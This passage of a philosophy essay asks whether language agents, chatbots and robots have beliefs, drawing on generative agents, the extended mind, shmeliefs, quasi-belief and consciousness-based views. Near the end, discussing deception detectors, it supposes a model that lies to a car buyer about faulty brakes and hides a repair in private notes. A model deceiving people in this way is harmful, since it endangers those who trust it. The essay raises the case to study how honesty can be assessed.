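They could reply that the model isn't a separate believer. They compare it to a cerebral cortex, which is part of a person rather than something that controls her from outside. All 25 agents share the model, but each run of it is short and separate. One run rates the importance of the empty refrigerator, another plans breakfast, and a third talks to Maria. Only the records carry information about Isabella from one run to the next. If anything goes on believing overnight that her refrigerator is empty, it is the model and her records together. This is a good account of who has the belief, but each run might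 still only be continuing a story about Isabella.

### Otto's notebook

Saving sentences in a file also looks more like taking notes than like believing. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that notes can be beliefs. In its example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

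"The Extended Mind" also describes a Twin Otto who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but he believes the museum is on 51st Street and goes there instead.

Someone might object that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer that this makes explaining his actions needlessly complicated. Otto uses his notebook all the time, so we would have to mention it whenever we explained what he did, even though we don't explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

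The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the claim that beliefs can lie outside the brain more contentious than their claim that thinking can use outside tools. But this dispute matters less for language agents, because an agent has no skin, and its files are no further outside it than its model is. It is more useful to compare the files with four features that make Otto's notebook a good candidate for belief:

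- He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can easily get at the information.
- He automatically accepts what it says.
- He accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

The agents clearly have the first feature, because the program looks up records whenever it plans or reacts. They seem to have the third as well, since the program gives the records to the model as facts about the character. They mostly lack the fourth, because the program adds observations without checking whether the agent accepts them, and the designers wrote the first records. But Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that belief requires this feature, since people might acquire beliefs through perception they aren't aware of.

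The second feature is less reliable. An agent called Tom said he wasn't sure whether there was a Valentine's Day party, but that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. The program had retrieved his record of agreeing to talk to her at the party, but not his record of hearing about the party. Clark and Chalmers describe Inga's friend Lucy, who has a poor connection to her own memory. They say she still has her beliefs if she can get at the information, but that we might hesitate to say so if she had to struggle for it with mixed results. Tom's knowledge of the party is like the second case, because the program retrieved only one of the two records.

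The comparison with Otto is also limited in a more basic way, because his notebook adds beliefs to a person who already has thousands. Before he opens it, he wants to see the exhibition, knows what a museum is, and can read. His case therefore doesn't show that giving a notebook to something with no beliefs would give it beliefs. We have good reason to count the records among the agent's beliefs if the model understands them, but otherwise they are like a notebook whose owner can't read.

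### Doing what the records say

The agents didn't always act on their records. Isabella's invitation reached 12 of them, but only five came to the party. Three others gave reasons for not coming; Rajiv, a painter, said he was busy with a show. The remaining four said they were interested but hadn't planned to come. People do this too, sometimes out of politeness. But these agents may have done it because the program retrieved the invitation when an interviewer asked about the party, but not when it planned their day. The record would then have affected what they said but not what they did.

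The agents also said things that weren't in their records. Isabella knew that a neighbour called Sam was running for mayor, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Another agent, Yuriko, said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, presumably because the model associated his name with the eighteenth-century economist. The files therefore aren't a complete list of what an agent treats as true.

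Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The full system's answers ranked above those from versions without some of the records and those that human workers had written in the same characters' voices. This suggests that the records help to make a character convincing, though a character can be convincing without believing anything.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but Goldstein and Levinstein also examined later evidence and consider it an open question whether language models have robust dispositions to act, which nearly all theories of belief and desire require. One reason for doubt is that a model only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that people also do a lot by writing, and that some models control robots. Google's PaLM-E can use a robotic arm to pick out a bag of crisps.

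In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a way to split some money, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT-3 made higher offers as proposer if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but it asked for a smaller share as responder if it had already played the proposer.

Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that models can take account of other players, but they don't consider it decisive. Playing another role first changes the text the model continues, and different text could lead to different offers even if the model had no goal. We would have better evidence of a goal if it stayed the same when we reworded the instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein recommend testing this because they regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

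They suggest two ways to reconcile instability with belief. Each conversation might produce a new agent with its own goals, such as writing a poem or winning at chess. Or the model might always have the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things because it is lying. The first is more promising, because the second could explain almost any set of answers unless we had independent evidence of what the model believed.

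Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They divide a task into steps, write and correct code in several files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a plan and then follow it. It is natural to explain this behavior by what an agent believes about the code and what it wants the code to do.

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution even here:

- Users set the agents' goals.
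- The agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones.
- Their training, instructions and prompts pull them in different directions, with no clear order of priority.

The first reason isn't very persuasive, since an employee can want to finish a task that her manager gave her. The second doesn't apply to agents that keep their files, as Isabella does. The third is more serious, and Isabella illustrates it. She rarely turned down suggestions for her party, even when they didn't suit her character. After other agents proposed events such as a Shakespeare reading, she said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect this was because the model's training had made it too cooperative.

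Keeping files also helps answer an objection based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton. She argues that we believe something only if we ought to give it up when we get strong evidence against it, which requires that we be able to give it up. A model's connections no longer change after training, so it might seem unable to give up what it has learned. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that it can still adjust to new information within a conversation. A language agent can write the new information down, so the change can last beyond the conversation.

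Geng and colleagues found that models' views and choices shifted, but this doesn't show that one stored state caused both shifts. A more direct test would be to edit a single record, as Li and colleagues edited the discs in Othello-GPT. If we changed "The refrigerator is empty" to "The refrigerator is full", Isabella should plan to cook at home and tell Maria not to bring food. When she found the refrigerator empty, she should change her plan and stop saying it was full. If only her answers changed, the record would be more like a line in a script than a belief.

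### What an agent wants and what is good for it

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask about beliefs and desires to find out whether things can go well or badly for an agent. According to desire-satisfaction theories, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. If Isabella really wants her party to succeed, it is good for her when guests arrive. The philosopher Chris Heathwood adds that we must be genuinely attracted to something, and not just tend to pursue it, because compulsions also involve such tendencies. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might count as attracted to something it pursues by reasoning from its basic goals, which doesn't obviously require feelings.

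Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents might be conscious, but they deny that something must be conscious for things to be good or bad for it. They imagine a being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences, and then give it a single experience of an unchanging white field. This doesn't seem to affect whether it is good for the being to get what it wants. The example shows that adding just any experience isn't enough, but consciousness could still matter as part of desire itself, if being drawn to something has to feel a certain way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that they may be wrong but urge caution, comparing harming an agent to pressing a button that pays you ten dollars but has a 10% chance of torturing a real person.

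## Belief-like states that are given another name

If we can't decide whether Isabella's records are beliefs, we could give them another name and leave the question open. Philosophers have also given another name to belief-like states in people, including some people who say that the Earth is flat.

### A flat-Earther who has lost track of a game

Suppose Dan says that the Earth is flat. He belongs to a flat-Earth group, shares its jokes, and spends his evenings collecting what he calls evidence. But he plans his holidays as everyone else does, and when a friend shows him a simple way to test the claim, he jokes and changes the subject. It is hard to see how he could believe that the Earth is flat, but he doesn't seem to be lying either.

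In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, Levy (2024) suggests that some people like Dan have mistaken an imagining for a belief. He calls such a state a shmelief and thinks it begins in play. Conspiracy theories are fun, and make heroes of the people who see through the deception. Someone can start by playing with the idea, become absorbed in it, and forget that it was a game. Children become absorbed in games too, but they come out of them easily. A child serving play-dough biscuits is taken aback if an adult bites into one. Dan is harder to bring back, because his friends support him and the theory predicts that the authorities will deny it.

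Levy borrows Frank Ramsey's comparison of beliefs to maps that we steer by. A map is useful only if it changes when the landscape does and if we consult it when choosing a route. So a belief should change in response to evidence and guide what we do when it is relevant. Everyone occasionally fails to update a belief or act on it, through tiredness or inattention. Dan fails regularly, even when the implications of his claim are obvious.

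Levy argues that people don't notice that their shmeliefs aren't beliefs because a shmelief usually has a duller belief at its core. Someone who says that a vaccine was designed to kill people may really believe that drug companies have manipulated trials, which is true of some of them. When she asks herself whether she believes what she says, she thinks of the evidence for the duller claim, finds it convincing, and goes back to making the exciting one.

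Levy thinks shmeliefs are rarer than writers such as Sebastian Dieguez and Neil Van Leeuwen suppose. Some people who report strange beliefs are insincere. Schaffner and Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Among people who said they had voted for Trump, 15% chose Trump's, although it was plainly smaller. They were probably showing support for him. Other people have never thought about the question and make up an answer on the spot.

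In other cases, people really do believe what they say, but the belief is too vague or complicated to guide them much. Many people believe the theory of evolution without being able to tell which claims about viruses conflict with it. Van Leeuwen cites evidence that Christians bid more in charity auctions on Sundays, which might suggest that they don't fully believe their religion on other days. Levy thinks it shows only that their beliefs guide them more when something brings those beliefs to mind.

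The best candidates for shmeliefs are therefore sincere and stable claims whose obvious consequences people ignore. According to the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, senior Democrats were abusing kidnapped children. Anyone who believed this had an obvious reason to try to free the children, but most people who repeated it didn't try. Some flat-Earthers do test their view, and Levy counts them as ordinary believers.

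One of Levy's examples is awkward for his view. He describes some of the people who invaded the US Capitol over a supposedly stolen election as shmelievers, yet they took serious risks because of what they said they believed. He could say that their more mundane core beliefs motivated them, but it would then be hard to tell which of their attitudes guided their behaviour.

### The same word for machines

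Levy's account doesn't transfer easily to computers. A shmeliever is wrong about her own attitude, so she must have some view about what she believes. A computer with no beliefs at all couldn't make that mistake. We could instead use the word differently and say that a machine has a shmelief that p if it is in a state that does for it what a belief that p does for a believer, but that we don't count as a belief. This differs from Levy's use, in which shmeliefs mostly fail to do what beliefs do.

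Schwitzgebel came close to this use, with a slightly different spelling. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who both find plaid dungarees hideous. They act, reason and feel in the same ways, but deep inside, Jordan works very differently from other people. If we said that Trina believes dungarees are hideous and Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a third word for what they share, if only because we can't see inside most people we meet. He suggests "lululieve". This third word would be the useful one, so he thinks it is what we meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

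Schwitzgebel describes a robot that helps nurses and fetches pills from a drawer. If someone secretly moves the pills, the robot still goes to the drawer at pill time. When it doesn't find them, it asks whether anybody has moved them and starts a search, rather than holding out an empty hand to the patient. People will naturally say that it thought the pills were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel marks his weaker sense of "belief" with an asterisk, but he expects people to stop pronouncing the asterisk until the word comes to mean what the robot has. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) similarly remarks that we might as well call a raccoon's state a belief, because we gain nothing by calling it a "registration".

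This is a good reason to want a word that covers both people and robots, but it doesn't show that the robot is like Jordan. Schwitzgebel stipulates that Jordan has the same experiences as Trina, including revulsion at the sight of dungarees, but the robot may have none. If experience matters to belief, the robot may lack something that Jordan has.

### Quasi-belief

*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by Chalmers, proposes another stand-in for belief, called quasi-belief. A system quasi-believes that p if we can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate method, as that of something that believes that p. Chalmers defines quasi-desires in the same way and calls the approach quasi-interpretivism.

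Chalmers defines quasi-belief the same way interpretationists define belief, but they offer their definition as a theory of what belief is, while he only stipulates what he means by a new word. Interpretationists therefore have to defend their definition against counterexamples, such as Block's lookup table. Chalmers can agree that the table believes nothing and still say that it quasi-believes that Aunt Bertha's garden needs rain. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism, another name for interpretationism, ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. Someone could accept that argument and still attribute quasi-beliefs to those systems.

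The term "quasi-belief" lets researchers discuss what a chatbot will do without first settling what belief is. Suppose a chatbot quasi-desires to help someone solve a puzzle and quasi-believes that the answer is "Tuesday". We can predict that it will suggest "Tuesday", and if that answer is wrong, we can look for what led the chatbot to it.

The term also leaves open whether the chatbot has real beliefs. In an abstract for a lecture in May 2026, Chalmers says that the language models we talk to are "at least" quasi-agents. By his definition, people have quasi-beliefs too, since we can interpret their behaviour in the same way. So anyone who says that a chatbot has *only* quasi-beliefs is making the further claim that it has no real beliefs, and needs an argument for it.

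Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds quasi-beliefs useful but too easy to attribute. Chalmers himself says they are easy to attribute, and gives the example of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. If it has a map of a flat, we can interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain shape and wanting to cover the floor. Congdon adds ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which we could describe as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing. He thinks the difference between ELIZA and a current model is more than one of degree, and that we must eventually decide which systems have actual beliefs.

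He may be right that we have to decide eventually, but Chalmers's definition doesn't prevent us from doing so. Similarly, a doctor can reasonably write "suspected fracture" as long as someone still orders the X-ray. The ease of attributing quasi-beliefs would be a problem only if people treated finding one as a discovery about the system's mind.

Congdon also objects that quasi-beliefs are unstable. If a user tells a chatbot to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs seem to reverse at once. He concludes that it is better to say models "predict" and "steer" than that they believe and desire. Chalmers thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough for us to ascribe many quasi-beliefs to a model, even if it has none on some subjects.

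Whether a chatbot playing a villain quasi-believes what it says depends on what counts as an "appropriate method" in the definition. If we interpret only the villain's lines, the system quasi-believes what a villain would believe. If we also count how it behaves before and after the performance, the best interpretation may be that it quasi-believes the opposite and is acting. Researchers still have to say how much of a system's behaviour they are interpreting, even if they add the prefix "quasi-". Saying that the chatbot predicts what a villain would say doesn't help much, because we still want to know what information it relies on when it books a flight.

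### What could be missing?

Suppose someone insists that the hospital robot has a shmelief about the pills and not a belief. We can ask what the robot's state lacks. There are three possible answers:

1. It lacks nothing that belongs to belief's role.
2. It lacks part of that role.
3. It has the whole role but lacks something else that belief requires.

Someone who gives the first answer and accepts state functionalism has to call the state a belief, because on that view any state with the right role is a belief, just as an electronic device is a lock if it does what a lock does. But functionalists disagree about what the right role is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that we can't use functionalism to determine whether a machine has beliefs until someone specifies the role. The argument also doesn't establish what the robot's belief is about.

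The second answer is more informative if it comes with details. For example, the robot might search the right drawer but be unable to use the same state to answer a nurse's question. A chatbot might abandon its answer when we rephrase the question, which is the kind of instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein. Engineers can test for each of these failures and may be able to fix them. Once we know which part is missing, "a state that guides search but not speech" is a more informative description than "shmelief." We also need to know how much a system can lack and still have beliefs, because, as *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* points out, many strict definitions of belief exclude beliefs that real people hold.

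It is harder to say whether a standard of correctness is part of belief's role. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the example of someone who falsely believes he is the head chef at a French restaurant. The belief might give him confidence in the kitchen, but it is defective because it is false. If he only imagined being the head chef, his imagining would not be defective. So even if a language model's states represent the world, they may not be beliefs, because truth may not be their standard of correctness.

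A functionalist can explain some of this by how a system responds to errors. When the robot finds the drawer empty, it stops treating the pills as being there and looks elsewhere. If it were only imagining, for a training exercise, that the pills were in the drawer, finding the drawer empty would give it no reason to stop. But a false belief that nobody will ever correct is still defective, so a tendency to correct errors can't be the whole explanation. Teleosemanticists can add that the state's purpose is to match where the pills are, and that a state can fail at its purpose even if the failure is never detected. A functionalist who accepts only causal roles can't appeal to purpose, and so would have to treat this standard of correctness as something extra.

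The third answer requires an argument that the feature machines lack matters to belief, because human believers also have features that don't, such as livers. Teleosemanticists who deny content to a machine that came together by chance have such an argument, since their theory makes content depend on history. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) mentions another possibility, that current AI systems lack the kind of agency believers need. Whether this belongs under the second or third answer depends on whether agency is itself a matter of functional role. The most common suggestion is that a believer has to be conscious.

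### Feeling convinced

Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, says that to believe something is to feel convinced of it, or to be disposed to. Before the US presidential election in November 2020, he doubted that Joe Biden would win. He became more confident as the votes came in, and a few days later he felt convinced. On his view, this feeling isn't a bodily sensation or a sentence heard in the mind, and you don't have to feel it all the time. You can believe that Paris is in France while thinking about lunch, because you would feel convinced of it if the question came up.

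Smithies argues against functionalism with the case of Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse. Strangely, this makes no difference to anything else. Karl isn't anxious and doesn't call the police. Smithies stipulates that Karl's feeling plays none of belief's usual role. Karl still seems irrational, both because he has no good evidence and because he does nothing about it. It wouldn't be irrational merely to imagine such a thing without evidence. Smithies therefore argues as follows:

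1. Feelings of conviction are subject to the same norms of rationality as beliefs.
2. Any mental state that is subject to those norms is a belief.
3. So feelings of conviction are beliefs.

David Lewis answered cases like this by saying that a person could have a belief with an abnormal role if it was the same kind of physical state that plays the normal role in other members of the population. Karl's conviction would then be a belief because states of that kind usually make people call the police. Smithies replies by imagining a Martian who is the only one of its kind and whose convictions have no normal role in anyone. Lewis had to say it had no beliefs, and he admitted this was counterintuitive.

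A functionalist can also question whether we have imagined Karl's conviction. If he isn't inclined to say that his spouse is an impostor, and wouldn't be surprised to learn otherwise, it is hard to see why his feeling is one of conviction. Smithies thinks we can imagine it because we know from our own case how conviction feels. I don't think the example refutes functionalism, since people who aren't already attracted to Smithies's view may be unable to imagine Karl as described.

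The argument is meant to show that feeling convinced is enough for belief, not that belief requires it. So even if the argument works, it doesn't show that the robot has no beliefs. Smithies has argued elsewhere for the stronger claim. Without it, we could say that Karl has a belief because of how he feels, and that the robot has one because of what its state does.

The second premise might even support the view that the robot has beliefs. According to Smithies, the norms for belief require, roughly, that our beliefs fit what we perceive, fit one another, and guide our actions in light of our desires. If the robot saw that the drawer was empty and went on planning as if it were full, we could criticise it on all three counts. Smithies can reply that the robot would only be malfunctioning, like a stopped clock, and that its state isn't mental. But he then needs a reason to treat the robot's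 failure differently from Karl's. If the reason is that Karl feels convinced and the robot doesn't, Smithies has assumed that the norms apply only to conscious thinkers.

Schwitzgebel gives consciousness a smaller role. He imagines someone who behaves as if plaid dungarees were hideous but feels delighted whenever she sees them. We would hesitate to say that she believes they are hideous, and he takes this to support his view that something with no experiences is at best a borderline believer.

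But a robot with no feelings differs from the woman, whose delight counts against the belief because it conflicts with how she behaves. The robot has no feelings to conflict with its behaviour. Schwitzgebel accepts that intuitions probably differ about beings that act as we do without any experiences. He includes experience in his account of belief mainly because we care about people's inner lives, not just about what they will do. We do, but we could talk about someone's beliefs and her experiences separately. He expects people to do something like this with robots, using "belief" for what robots do and other words for consciousness.

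Some functionalists would go further and argue that if conviction, like pain, is a functional state, then a robot with the right organisation would have the feeling of conviction it supposedly lacks. This reply depends on functionalism about experience, which many functionalists about belief reject.

### Consciousness and what a thought is about

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argued that every unconscious belief must be a state that could in principle become conscious. He started from the fact that we always think of things in some particular way. You can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, if you don't know that water is H₂O. Searle thought that no facts about behaviour or nerve cells, described from outside, could settle which of these you wanted. A conscious thought does present things in a particular way, and he concluded that an unconscious belief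 can do so only because it could produce a conscious thought. On this view, a machine that could never be conscious would have no beliefs, even unconscious ones.

A functionalist can reply that a state's role also distinguishes ways of thinking about a thing. Suppose the robot has one record for "Mr Lee's drawer" and another for "the second drawer on the left", and hasn't learned that they are the same drawer. It goes straight to the drawer if a nurse asks it to open the second drawer on the left, but starts a search if she asks it to open Mr Lee's drawer. This difference would remain if we replaced the labels with meaningless codes, although Searle might say that the labels describe the drawer in two ways only to us. We could still dispute exactly how each record represents the drawer, just as philosophers dispute what a frog or a rabbit represents.

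Searle's account of unconscious belief also uses something like a causal role. He holds that while you are asleep, your belief that water is wet has its content because of the conscious thoughts it could produce. Functionalists can fairly ask why, if a link to possible conscious thoughts can give a state content, links to perception, inference and action can't. Searle would answer that only conscious thoughts have content of their own to pass on, but functionalists deny this.

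Some philosophers go further and try to explain all content by experience. They sometimes appeal to Galen Strawson's example in which Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listen to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences seem to differ because only Jacques understands what he hears. If understanding has its own feel, perhaps that feel gives his thoughts their content. Smithies makes a related claim about belief, that being convinced that p feels different from being convinced that not-p.

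Understanding the news may cause Jacques's experience to differ from Jack's, rather than consist in having that experience. The words lead him to expect other words, call up images, and let him draw conclusions, any of which could change how listening feels. Experience alone also can't determine what a thought is about. You and your double on Twin Earth have the same experiences, although you think about water and your double thinks about XYZ. Smithies accepts that people with identical experiences can have thoughts with different contents if their surroundings differ.

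Someone who grounds content in experience can answer that experience provides the narrow content that you and your double share, and that the surroundings provide the rest. Experience then has the role that conceptual role had in Block's theory. One reason to prefer experience is that it seems to make content definite. A program alone doesn't settle whether it simulates a war or a game of chess, but a person who is consciously thinking about chess doesn't wonder whether she is thinking about a war. This is an advantage if introspection can be trusted here. But connecting the program to a camera and an arm also ruled out the war, and that didn't require making the program conscious.

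### When the other word is good enough

Smithies quotes Chalmers's advice to ask what we want X to do, and see what can do it, instead of asking what X is. This advice works well for the words that stand in for belief, because people want to know what machines believe for different reasons.

Substitutes such as "quasi-belief" are as useful as "belief" for predicting behavior. If we know that the robot quasi-believes that the pills are in the drawer and quasi-desires to deliver them, we can predict that it will go to the drawer. Calling its state a real belief wouldn't improve the prediction. Whichever term we used, we would still need to know whether the state is stable and what else the robot is trying to do.

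The two stand-ins differ in what they can explain. A quasi-belief can reveal a pattern that connects the robot's trip to the drawer, its question to the nurse, and its search of the cupboards, but the definition of a quasi-belief doesn't specify what produces the pattern. Block's table would have the same quasi-beliefs as a machine that stored one fact and reasoned from it. A shmelief, in the sense stipulated for machines, is an inner state that plays the role of a belief, so it can explain why changing one record would change all three actions. An engineer who wants to repair the robot needs that kind of explanation, but she doesn't need to know whether the state should be called a belief.

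To assess honesty, we need a way to tell what a system takes to be true apart from what it says. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a pragmatic definition of belief, taken from Dennett's intentional stance, that is close to the definition of quasi-belief. The paper warns that such beliefs can be harder to ascribe to language models than to people or animals, because the beliefs change easily with context. Models also tend to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part.

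Suppose we tell a model that it is selling a car with bad brakes, and it writes to a buyer that the brakes are fine. It may be deceiving the buyer, or it may be playing a seller who doesn't know about the fault. If it also steers the buyer away from a test drive and books a brake repair in its private notes, deception is the better interpretation. A stand-in for belief is enough when the aim is to protect the buyer, who is in danger whether or not the model has beliefs in the full sense. But a description that also fits a Roomba can't justify blame, because when we call a person a liar, we hold her responsible for saying what she believed to be false.

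We need to separate moral questions about machines in the same way. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* suggests that if current AI systems have only "belief-like states", most of its claims about the ethics of their beliefs would still apply. This is plausible for questions about the effects on people. If a bank's program wrongly predicts that Ann won't repay a loan, and the bank turns her down, she suffers the same harm whether the prediction is a belief or only resembles one.

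The choice of word matters much more when the question is what we owe to the machine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that things can go well or badly for language agents depends on those agents having real desires. A Roomba quasi-desires to cover the floor, but we don't harm it by closing a door, so finding quasi-desires in an agent doesn't show that it has interests. Genuine beliefs might not be enough either. If only beings that can feel have interests, the hospital robot could believe, in every sense a functionalist recognises, that its pills were missing, and still nothing would be good or bad for it.
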